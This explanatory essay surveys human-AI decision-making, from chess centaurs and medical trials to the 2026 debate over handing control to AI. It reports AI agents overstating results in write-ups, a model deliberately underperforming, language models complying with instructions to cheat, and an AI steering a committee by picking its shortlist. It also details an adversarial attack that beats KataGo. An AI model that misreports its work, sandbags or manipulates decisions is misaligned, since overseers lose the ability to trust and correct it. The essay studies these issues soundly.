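These draws show that whatever a champion adds is almost never enough to beat another strong player with a program. They don't prove that people add nothing. Chess is probably a draw with good play from both sides, so two excellent teams will draw whether or not a person has improved their moves. No program competes alone in these finals either, so the results don't directly compare teams with programs playing by themselves.

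Edwards thought the best remaining chance was slow manoeuvring behind a fixed pawn structure, where a plan takes longer to work than a program can look ahead. He tried this in the 32nd final against Sergey Osipov and needed 37 moves to induce a single pawn advance. He believed he could force the next one too, but only after more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. The 50-move rule would have ended the game first, so he changed plans and drew. He may well have planned further ahead than the programs could calculate, though nobody knows whether the plan would have won.

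The federation's players are now looking for ways to separate the draws. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the share of draws in many tournaments at about 98% and announces a trial of a scoring system that gives some draws more credit than others. In a drawn game, the player who finishes with more material gets three points and the opponent gets one. If people do still add strength, this finer scale is more likely to show it.

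People may also have begun to contribute more by managing programs than by finding moves. Ciancarini and Pareschi summarise research by Krakowski and colleagues, who found that chess ability predicted results less well once strong programs took part, while skill at choosing and tuning the programs mattered more. A correspondence player who buys better hardware or notices that two programs disagree is making planning decisions, even if a program finds every move.

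### Choosing between two partners

A partner who is weaker overall will sometimes have the better idea. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) measured how much a team could gain from this. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a human rated about 1,900, with a version of Leela, which had learned from self-play. When the two disagreed, a selector chose between their moves. The team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish that the researchers had weakened to make the contest fairly close.

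| Who chose the move | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| A strong chess program, choosing between their moves | 48–50% |
| A network trained to choose between the partners | 54% |
| A near-ideal selector | 80% |

The trained network was never given the rules of chess or the moves the partners were proposing. It learned from game results which partner to choose in which kind of position, and it chose better than a far stronger chess program did. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the stronger program chose badly because it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. The best move for an expert may be a poor choice for a team that can't follow it up.

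The strong program at its deepest setting would have scored 94% playing alone, so anyone who had it would let it play. The result is useful when no such expert is available, as is usually the case at the frontier of a field.

The gains shrank when the researchers paired Maia with stronger versions of Leela. The teams showed some synergy at the smallest gap in strength and none at the larger ones, although a near-ideal selector could still have found a good deal of synergy. That selector played out each option against the actual opponent, which no real team could do, and it rarely chose the weaker partner. Similarly, a person working with a much stronger program has a few chances to improve the result and many to spoil it, and cannot easily tell them apart.

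The simulation leaves out most of what people do in such teams. Maia could only propose moves, whereas Cramton and Stephen prepared openings and directed the search. Direct evidence on real teams is scarce. Ciancarini and Pareschi found that only seven of 84 recent groups of studies on chess and reasoning measured synergy, and none of those was about a language model.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

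Researchers have tested this question more often outside chess. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, so the researchers could calculate both synergy and augmentation.

On average, combinations of people and AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 worse). The typical loss was modest, since a score 0.23 standard deviations below average is at about the 41st percentile. The result depended heavily on the task and on whether the person or the AI was better at it.

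| Experiments | Effect of combining, compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People did better alone than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI did better alone than people | −0.54 |
| Deciding between options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or images | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |

Two of the experiments illustrate the pattern. In both, a person saw the AI's answer and decided whether to follow it. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. People who know the subject well can tell when the AI is wrong, while those who do worse than the AI tend to overrule it when it is right. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference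 on average.

Vaccaro and colleagues compare each combination with whichever did better alone in that experiment, the person or the AI. This is somewhat unfair to combinations, because when people and AI are about equally good, chance will make one of them look better. That could explain part of the average loss, but it is unlikely to explain a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better. More importantly, nearly all the experiments gave the person and the AI the same task. Only three divided the work between them in advance, as a company does when it has a person decide what code is for and an agent write it.

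The experiments also predate current models. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so if the pattern still holds, a larger share of human-AI combinations should now do worse than the AI alone. The pattern may not hold for long conversations with an agent, which few of the experiments involved.

### Later studies in medicine

The largest recent trial, MASAI, did divide the work in advance. It was a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with about 106,000 women (Hernström and colleagues, 2025). Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, a program scored the risk, one radiologist read most scans and two read the riskiest, and the radiologists made the final decision. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary group, and did 44% fewer readings.

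This is strong evidence that AI can improve radiologists' work. But the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show that the radiologists improved the work of the AI. Hospitals had good reasons not to run such a group, mostly to do with responsibility and the harm rare errors can cause rather than average accuracy.

Smaller studies have compared people using AI with both people alone and AI alone. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) reports a study in which 92 doctors decided how to treat patients in difficult cases. Doctors who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with ordinary reference material, but about the same as GPT-4 alone. The study therefore found augmentation (doctors did better with GPT-4 than without it) but no sign of synergy (the combination doing better than either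 alone).

Members of the public did much worse. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the descriptions directly, language models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no more often than people who used whatever they normally would at home.

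People often left out details that the model needed, and they did not always follow its correct suggestions. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the patient had specific knowledge of the symptoms and the model had the medical knowledge, and much was lost in communication between them. Better questions from a newer model might prevent much of this loss, even without any more medical knowledge.

### Authority and effort

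All these experiments treat a person's effort as fixed. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) shows why an organisation might leave a decision with a person even if the AI decides better on average. Its model adapts Aghion and Tirole's, in which people investigate harder when no one can overrule them.

Suppose that the AI identifies a good option in 80% of cases and finds nothing in the rest. Its choices are worth 100 to the organisation. The person's are worth 90, because her preferences differ slightly from the organisation's. If she has authority, she investigates thoroughly and finds her preferred option in 70% of cases, and follows the AI in the others. If the AI has authority, her findings matter only in the 20% of cases where it has found nothing, so she makes less effort and succeeds in only 20% of them. (All these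 figures are invented for illustration.)

| | Person has authority | AI has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the person's choices | 0.7 × 90 = 63 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 90 = 3.6 |
| Value of the AI's choices | 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 |
| Total | 87 | 83.6 |

Working alone, the AI would produce 80 and the person 63. The organisation still does best by giving her authority, because it gets her effort as well as the AI's advice. If her effort did not depend on having authority, the organisation should give authority to the AI, since the total would then be 80 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 90 = 92.6. In this example, giving her authority is therefore better only if her effort would otherwise fall from 70% to below about 39%.

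As the AI improves, the reason to give the human authority disappears. Once the AI finds a good option in more than 90% of cases, the organisation should give authority to the AI, even if the human stops investigating altogether.

Athey, Bryan and Gans also conclude that an organisation that needs its staff's effort may do better with a less reliable AI. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) provides some evidence for this. In the study, 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with AI advice. Those who received better advice became less careful and were less accurate than those who received worse advice.

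However, formal authority does not guarantee effort. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could refuse dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they refused only about one in 20. The person in the model gets her preferred option by deciding, whereas someone who approves a computer's commands all afternoon gets very little from it. The model therefore supports letting people make choices they care about, such as what to build or which problem to study, much more than having them approve every step.

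### A superhuman Go program that people can beat

A program can be far stronger than any person on average and still fail badly in positions a beginner would handle correctly. A clear example is KataGo, a Go program that learned from self-play and plays much better than the best professionals.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program could query KataGo's network during training, and training it took only a small fraction of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, but ordinary amateurs could beat it.

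In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program made a small, secure group and led KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones. It then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo's network rated the ring as safe, so its search spent little time on lines in which the ring was captured. By the time the search detected the threat, KataGo could no longer save the stones.

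Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, studied these games until he could use the method himself. In early 2023 he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based player on a public server, without computer help during play. He drew the program's play to other parts of the board while he completed the ring. He told the Financial Times that a human would have spotted the threat easily.

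KataGo's developers then trained it on positions of this kind, which made it much more resistant to the original attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested that defence and two others by training new attackers against each, and found that none removed the underlying problem. The new attackers won 91% of games against the version trained on such positions, 81% against a version trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and 78% against one with a different type of neural network. Some of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and others exploited different blunders.

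A person watching KataGo could therefore have improved its results in these games by pointing out that the ring was in danger, even though the same person would generally have weakened it by choosing its moves. But a program discovered the weakness. Players had studied KataGo and similar programs for years without noticing it, because ordinary games seldom produce such rings. People who watch only normal play will rarely see the cases in which they could help, which suggests using automated attacks to search for failures and having people judge what the attacks find.

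### Choosing the next step in research

Games and medical cases have right answers, or at least a final score, so human judgement is easier to test there than in research, much of which consists of deciding what to try next. Claude Code users still make about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions, so people's judgement would also have the most effect on planning.

Claude is already far ahead of people at research tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The 52-fold speedup was possible partly because the starting code left a lot of room for improvement, but the comparison with people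 is fair because they started from the same code.

Anthropic tested how well models choose the next step in research. It selected 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers were using Claude to investigate an open-ended problem. At each moment, the researcher had taken a direction that turned out to be a detour. Anthropic showed various models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

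Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison favoured the models. It chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so a model could win by suggesting something reasonable. As a check, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The two figures give a rough estimate of Claude's overall win rate. If a share *b* of a researcher's choices are detours, Claude would win about 0.64*b* + 0.20(1 − *b*) of all comparisons. With *b* at 10%, that is about 24%. Claude would win half of them only if about 68% of the researcher's choices were detours, which would be a very poor record. The estimate treats every choice as either a detour or a strong move and ignores how much better the winning suggestion was, but it shows that the 64% figure does not mean Claude had better judgement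 than Anthropic's researchers.

The increase from 51% to 64% is more informative because all the models were tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is unclear. A judge model from the same family as the models being tested might also favor suggestions that resemble its own.

A researcher might still gain a lot from asking Claude at the right moments. If she kept all her strong choices and took Claude's advice only when she was about to make a poor one, she would do better than either she or Claude would alone. But she would face the difficulty Shoresh and Loewenstein found in chess, which is that she would need to recognise those moments in advance. If she could do that reliably, she would presumably avoid many of the poor choices anyway.

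### Open-ended research projects

A whole project tests judgement more thoroughly than a single step. In Anthropic's April 2026 project on supervising stronger models, Claude agents closed 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers closed about 23%.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two researchers working normal hours for a week would put in about 80. The comparison is still partly fair, because being able to buy research at about $22 an hour is a real advantage. But the difference in hours means the result shows more about how much agents can try than about how well they choose what to try. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so an agent could find out whether an idea worked without judging for itself.

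Agents have done much worse when they had to produce an idea as good as the best recent human one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

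Epoch AI set a demanding standard by selecting a method because people had succeeded with it, whereas Anthropic selected moments at which people had failed. Many other researchers had presumably tried to improve training in the same period and achieved less. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have achieved only a small part of the gain. A fairer test would give people and agents the same new problem and resources, and the result would be published whoever won.

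Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to ordinary scientific practice. They gave agents two research questions from unpublished work, so the agents could not have read the answers. The original authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to give a success rate, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach. Still, the agents did all the engineering and could build and run whatever they decided to test, so the failure was in the research.

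The agents in Epoch AI's test also overstated their results in their write-ups. For a company that uses agents to do research, this may be a worse fault than a shortage of ideas. The company loses little by running several poor projects if someone can tell that they are poor, but a manager who relied on the agents' own reports to choose what to scale up could use a large training run on a method that barely works.

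## Whether people should keep decisions that machines could make better

Suppose a program predicts the results of surgery more accurately than any doctor, and it predicts that an operation would give a patient two more years of life. The patient understands the prediction and refuses, because she would rather die sooner than spend months in hospital. A surgeon who operated anyway would commit assault, even if the program had also correctly predicted that she would later be glad of it. The program's accuracy gives her a good reason to consider its prediction, but the decision is hers because it concerns her own body.

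People can have a lot at stake in a decision without being entitled to make it. An airline passenger may die in a bad landing, but she has no right to take the controls. Studies of human and machine accuracy are therefore relevant to who should decide, but they can't settle the question. Someone who wants people to keep a decision that a machine would make better needs a reason other than accuracy.

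### Legitimacy and the ability to reverse course

A decision is legitimate if the people bound by it have reason to accept it even when they think it is wrong. Voters who lose an election usually accept the result because they took part and can try again in a few years. They would have neither reason to accept tax rates set by an AI system, even if those rates were better than a parliament's. According to the Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me*, decisions made with AI are democratically legitimate only if they remain under identifiable human authority and are transparent enough for people to contest. If an AI system rejects a tenant's claim for housing benefit, the tenant needs to know why and be able to reach someone who can change the decision.

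This is a strong argument against an AI ruler but a weaker one against limited delegation. Elected governments let unelected central bankers set interest rates, and most people regard this as legitimate because a legislature can take the power back. A legislature could delegate a decision to an AI system on the same terms.

Much then depends on whether the legislature would be able to take the power back. A legal right to dismiss the system is of little use if nobody is left who can take over its work immediately. Private companies have a similar problem, and competition makes it worse, because a company that keeps a slower human department in reserve has higher costs than one that closes it.

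### The loss of skill

People who stop making a decision tend to get worse at it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

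Researchers at MIT have modelled how this could affect a whole society. In their model, people who learn something for themselves also add to a stock of general knowledge that everyone uses. Accurate advice from an AI agent gives each person less reason to learn, so the stock shrinks. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but with very accurate AI the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit of the advice. The model can also have a tipping point, because people have to keep learning to maintain the stock.

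Losing a skill matters most when people may need it again, either to take over if the machine fails or to judge its work. Few people regret that clerks no longer add up long columns of figures. When a skill does matter, an organisation can often preserve it by having staff practise on a sample of cases, as pilots practise in simulators, instead of having them make every decision. The risk of losing skills is therefore a reason for people to keep making some decisions, but rarely all the decisions of one kind.

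### Responsibility and dishonesty

Another reason for people to keep decisions is that a person can be held accountable for them. A manager who might lose her job over a bad decision has a reason to take care, and the people she harms have someone to blame or sue. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to name a person for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out.

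This assumes that people who instruct a machine feel responsible for what it does. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. Participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, earning more money for higher reported numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report for them.

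| How the participant took part | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% |
| Wrote a rule saying what to report for each roll | 75% |
| Chose the examples from which the machine would learn | 50% |
| Set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

To cheat, participants who wrote rules had to tell the machine to report, for example, a six after a roll of two, while those who set a goal only had to turn a dial towards profit. People cheated most when they could get the machine to misreport rolls without explicitly telling it to. This held whether participants chose to delegate or had to, so dishonest people choosing to use the machine cannot fully explain it.

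Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. Participants did not always ask the machines to cheat more than they asked the people to. But when the instructions called for full cheating, the models were far more likely than the human agents to comply. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A company that automates a job may therefore lose the safeguard of an employee who would refuse to falsify a report.

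The experiments weaken the version of the responsibility argument in which people set the goals and machines handle the details, as mostly happens with coding agents. Someone can still be held responsible under this arrangement, but participants cheated most when they delegated this way. However, they faced no penalty for cheating. A manager who knew that a court would treat "maximise profit" as her own instruction to break the law might choose her words more carefully. The results therefore support holding people liable for the foreseeable effects of the goals they set, and requiring explicit instructions where the temptation to cheat is strong.

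Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an experiment in which members of a group paid into a common fund and would probably all lose money if it fell short of a target. Groups reached the target more often when their members delegated to artificial agents. An agent committed its owner in advance, so the owner couldn't stop paying when tempted or resentful. The paper also cites earlier research in which people who had to choose a human agent tended to pick one who would give little away, so using an agent to do something unattractive is not new.

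### How a committee can lose control

People can lose control of an institution gradually, without handing it over all at once. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to describe how this can happen.

The basic concept is the *decisive coalition*, a group whose members can settle a decision by agreeing, whatever anyone else wants. The coalition is *minimal* if removing any one member would end this power. In a five-person hospital committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

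Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways control shifts. One is *human disenfranchisement*, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If a hospital cuts a committee to three members because software does the preparation, two people can make decisions that used to require three.

In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems join the group that decides. Suppose the hospital instead keeps five seats and gives two to AI systems. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one consists entirely of people. Six contain two people and one AI system, and three contain one person and both systems. With both systems' support, one person can therefore outvote the other two. If the hospital gives a third seat to AI and all three systems are copies of one model that always agree, they form a majority in every vote, and the two remaining people can vote but never change a result.

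This is the end state of the model, in which one minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would also fit this definition, so we also need to look at who belongs to the coalition.

In *AI agenda control*, people keep every seat but an AI system selects the options they see. Suppose the five members can afford only one of three things and rank them as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
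|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Scanner | Nurses | Repairs |
| Two | Nurses | Repairs | Scanner |
| One | Repairs | Scanner | Nurses |

The scanner beats the nurses 3–2, the nurses beat the repairs 4–1, and the repairs beat the scanner 3–2. An AI system that draws up a shortlist of two can therefore produce any of the three results by choosing which option to leave out, without lying or casting a vote. Groups don't often have circular preferences like these, but even without them, a system can change the result by leaving out the most popular option.

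Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation for fields such as government, weapons and critical infrastructure. A rule requiring four human members would have kept the AI systems from outvoting people, but it would not have addressed the shortlist. To address that, the committee would need the right to see the rejected options and add its own.

Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to track these coalitions over time, because no single change looks catastrophic, and to test whether they could restore human decision-making. These are good recommendations, but counting votes will miss some of the loss of human control. A member who always votes as the software recommends is still counted as a human vote, though Aghion and Tirole would say that the software has the real authority. Moon and Boudreaux partly allow for this by proposing tests of how far AI influences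 outcomes, but that influence will be much harder to measure than the composition of a committee.

### The case for handing decisions over

Keeping a decision can hurt people who had no say in who would make it. Suppose a program classifies 1,000 patients' scans as healthy or diseased and gets 50 wrong. A doctor with a veto reverses 100 of its answers, 20 of them wrong and 80 right. Errors rise from 50 to 110, so the veto gives 60 more patients a wrong answer. If missed diseases and false alarms are equally harmful, the veto helps only when more than half of the reversals correct a mistake.

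Some decisions also have to be made faster than a person can react. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 45 metres in the second and a half its driver takes to react. Requiring a person to approve emergency braking would in effect prevent the car from braking in time.

Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, attributes a broader argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and others. They think that when AI has been shown to outperform people at work such as treating illness and averting catastrophes, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control of that work. Supporters of this view argue, for example, that if the statistics show self-driving cars are safer, people should drive much less, or not at all.

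Supporters can answer the legitimacy argument too. The patient who refused surgery could also have told her doctor to do whatever the program recommended, and that would have been her own choice. A public that votes to let a machine make some decision is governing itself, at least as long as it can vote again.

The case for letting machines decide is convincing when people agree on the goal and can measure the results, as they can with road deaths. It is much weaker for tax rates, because people disagree about what a good tax system would achieve, so there is no agreed measure on which a machine could do better. A good average can also hide a weakness that every copy of a program shares. The copies may all fail on the same unusual case, as KataGo did with its rings of stones, while different doctors make different mistakes.

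### The dispute of November 2026

The disagreement became public on 25 November 2026, when the news site Axios published Mills's report. People familiar with discussions inside Anthropic told her that some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

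Mills also collected some of Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, Amodei told The New York Times that people should want to leave decisions to AI where lives and safety are at stake, though society would need time to adapt. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems decide what to reward in people and distribute resources accordingly, perhaps using principles derived from human values. But he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

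Amodei answered the same day in a long post on X. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He argued that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and compared the question to old arguments that an autocrat's efficiency does not justify the loss of self-determination.

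Anthropic's CEO accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a task from beginning to end. For tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, he thought more AI agency was "clearly desirable in many cases" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He added that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, to limit job disruption or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI on its own.

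Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks fit his distinction, since an AI system that treats a patient or drives a car is completing a task. The economy described in his essay does not fit it, because deciding how to distribute a society's resources is a large part of governing. But he offered that economy as one possibility, which is weak evidence that he wants it.

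The distinction between completing a task and governing people is useful, but it blurs when many small tasks add up. An AI system that processes one benefit claim is completing a task. If it processes every claim in the country and nobody hears appeals, it governs the claimants in an important respect. The difference depends on whether people outside the system can still change its rules and results.

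Before Amodei's post, two rival executives had defended human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman thought control could pass to AI by accident or by design, and that he and Greg Brockman agreed handing it over would be a "terrible idea".

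Amodei dismissed such statements by unnamed rivals as slogans from people who were not "doing anything different in their products". He had a point. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) described "deciding what is worth doing" as a key long-term role for people. It also made an automated AI researcher one of OpenAI's three main goals and forecast that AI would do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. The two aims are compatible if people keep choosing the direction, but Anthropic could describe its own plans in almost the same words. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei's criticism.

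The companies' stated positions are therefore closer than the argument suggests. All the companies oppose an AI government and sell systems that take over more work. The disagreement is about what should happen if AI becomes both trustworthy and much wiser than people. According to Mills, some Anthropic employees think people should then give up control in many cases.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

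OpenAI gave its own answer five days later in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their main reason, quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), is that people may be unable to control an AI system "vastly beyond our understanding", even if its goals match theirs perfectly.

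The best argument for people keeping decisions is that if they can't follow a system's reasons, they can't tell whether its goals still match theirs, or what they would be reversing if they overruled it. This argument doesn't depend on the machine being wrong or malicious. Supporters of handing over decisions could reply that patients already trust surgeons whose reasoning they can't follow, but other surgeons can check a surgeon's work, and no person could check the work of a system far more capable than any human.

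*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two principles of OpenAI's proposal. AI companies would agree on limits that could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

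The suggested measure is *perplexity*. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had proposed it a week earlier and included OpenAI's own scores. Perplexity equals *e* raised to the power of the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.9 gives a perplexity of about 6.7. Developers measure perplexity after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from text, and before reinforcement learning.

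Perplexity is useful because researchers can forecast it before a run finishes, and because it has continued to track progress while many other tests have become too easy for models. It may also be harder for a model to manipulate than a test score, since a model like Astra can deliberately underperform when told to.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. The first was that loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures for this objection.

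| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Combined capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. OpenAI's longer record also supports the objection. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

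Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse without making the model any weaker. Even when companies report their losses honestly, the figures can be hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another splits it into 80 with an average loss of 2.4. The second predicts the whole passage better, with a total loss of 192 against 200, but its perplexity is worse, at 11 against 7.4. Companies could correct for this by testing every model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but deliberate manipulation would be harder to correct.

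His third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a related concern from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

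A limit on perplexity might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that published reasoning models whose perplexity stayed the same improved about 52% as fast as the best published models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would, particularly once a cap gave companies a reason to put everything into the other stages.

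Kaplan's objections show that perplexity should not be the only limit, but OpenAI had not proposed that it should be. Pachocki wanted limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan would also track loss, along with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. In addition, he would have a company wait for a period after training a new model before using its frontier-advancing internal models to develop stronger AI, as Amodei proposed.

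Kaplan's additional measures are closer to what people need to know to stay in control, though they are harder to standardise than a single number. As another measure, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each company publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check it. If a company builds a model in two months and needs six to check it, its overseers fall further behind with every release, whatever the model's perplexity.

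OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it has not proposed a way for society to do so. An agreement among companies would leave the decision with their executives. A limit meant to preserve human self-determination would be much more legitimate if people outside the companies helped to set it.
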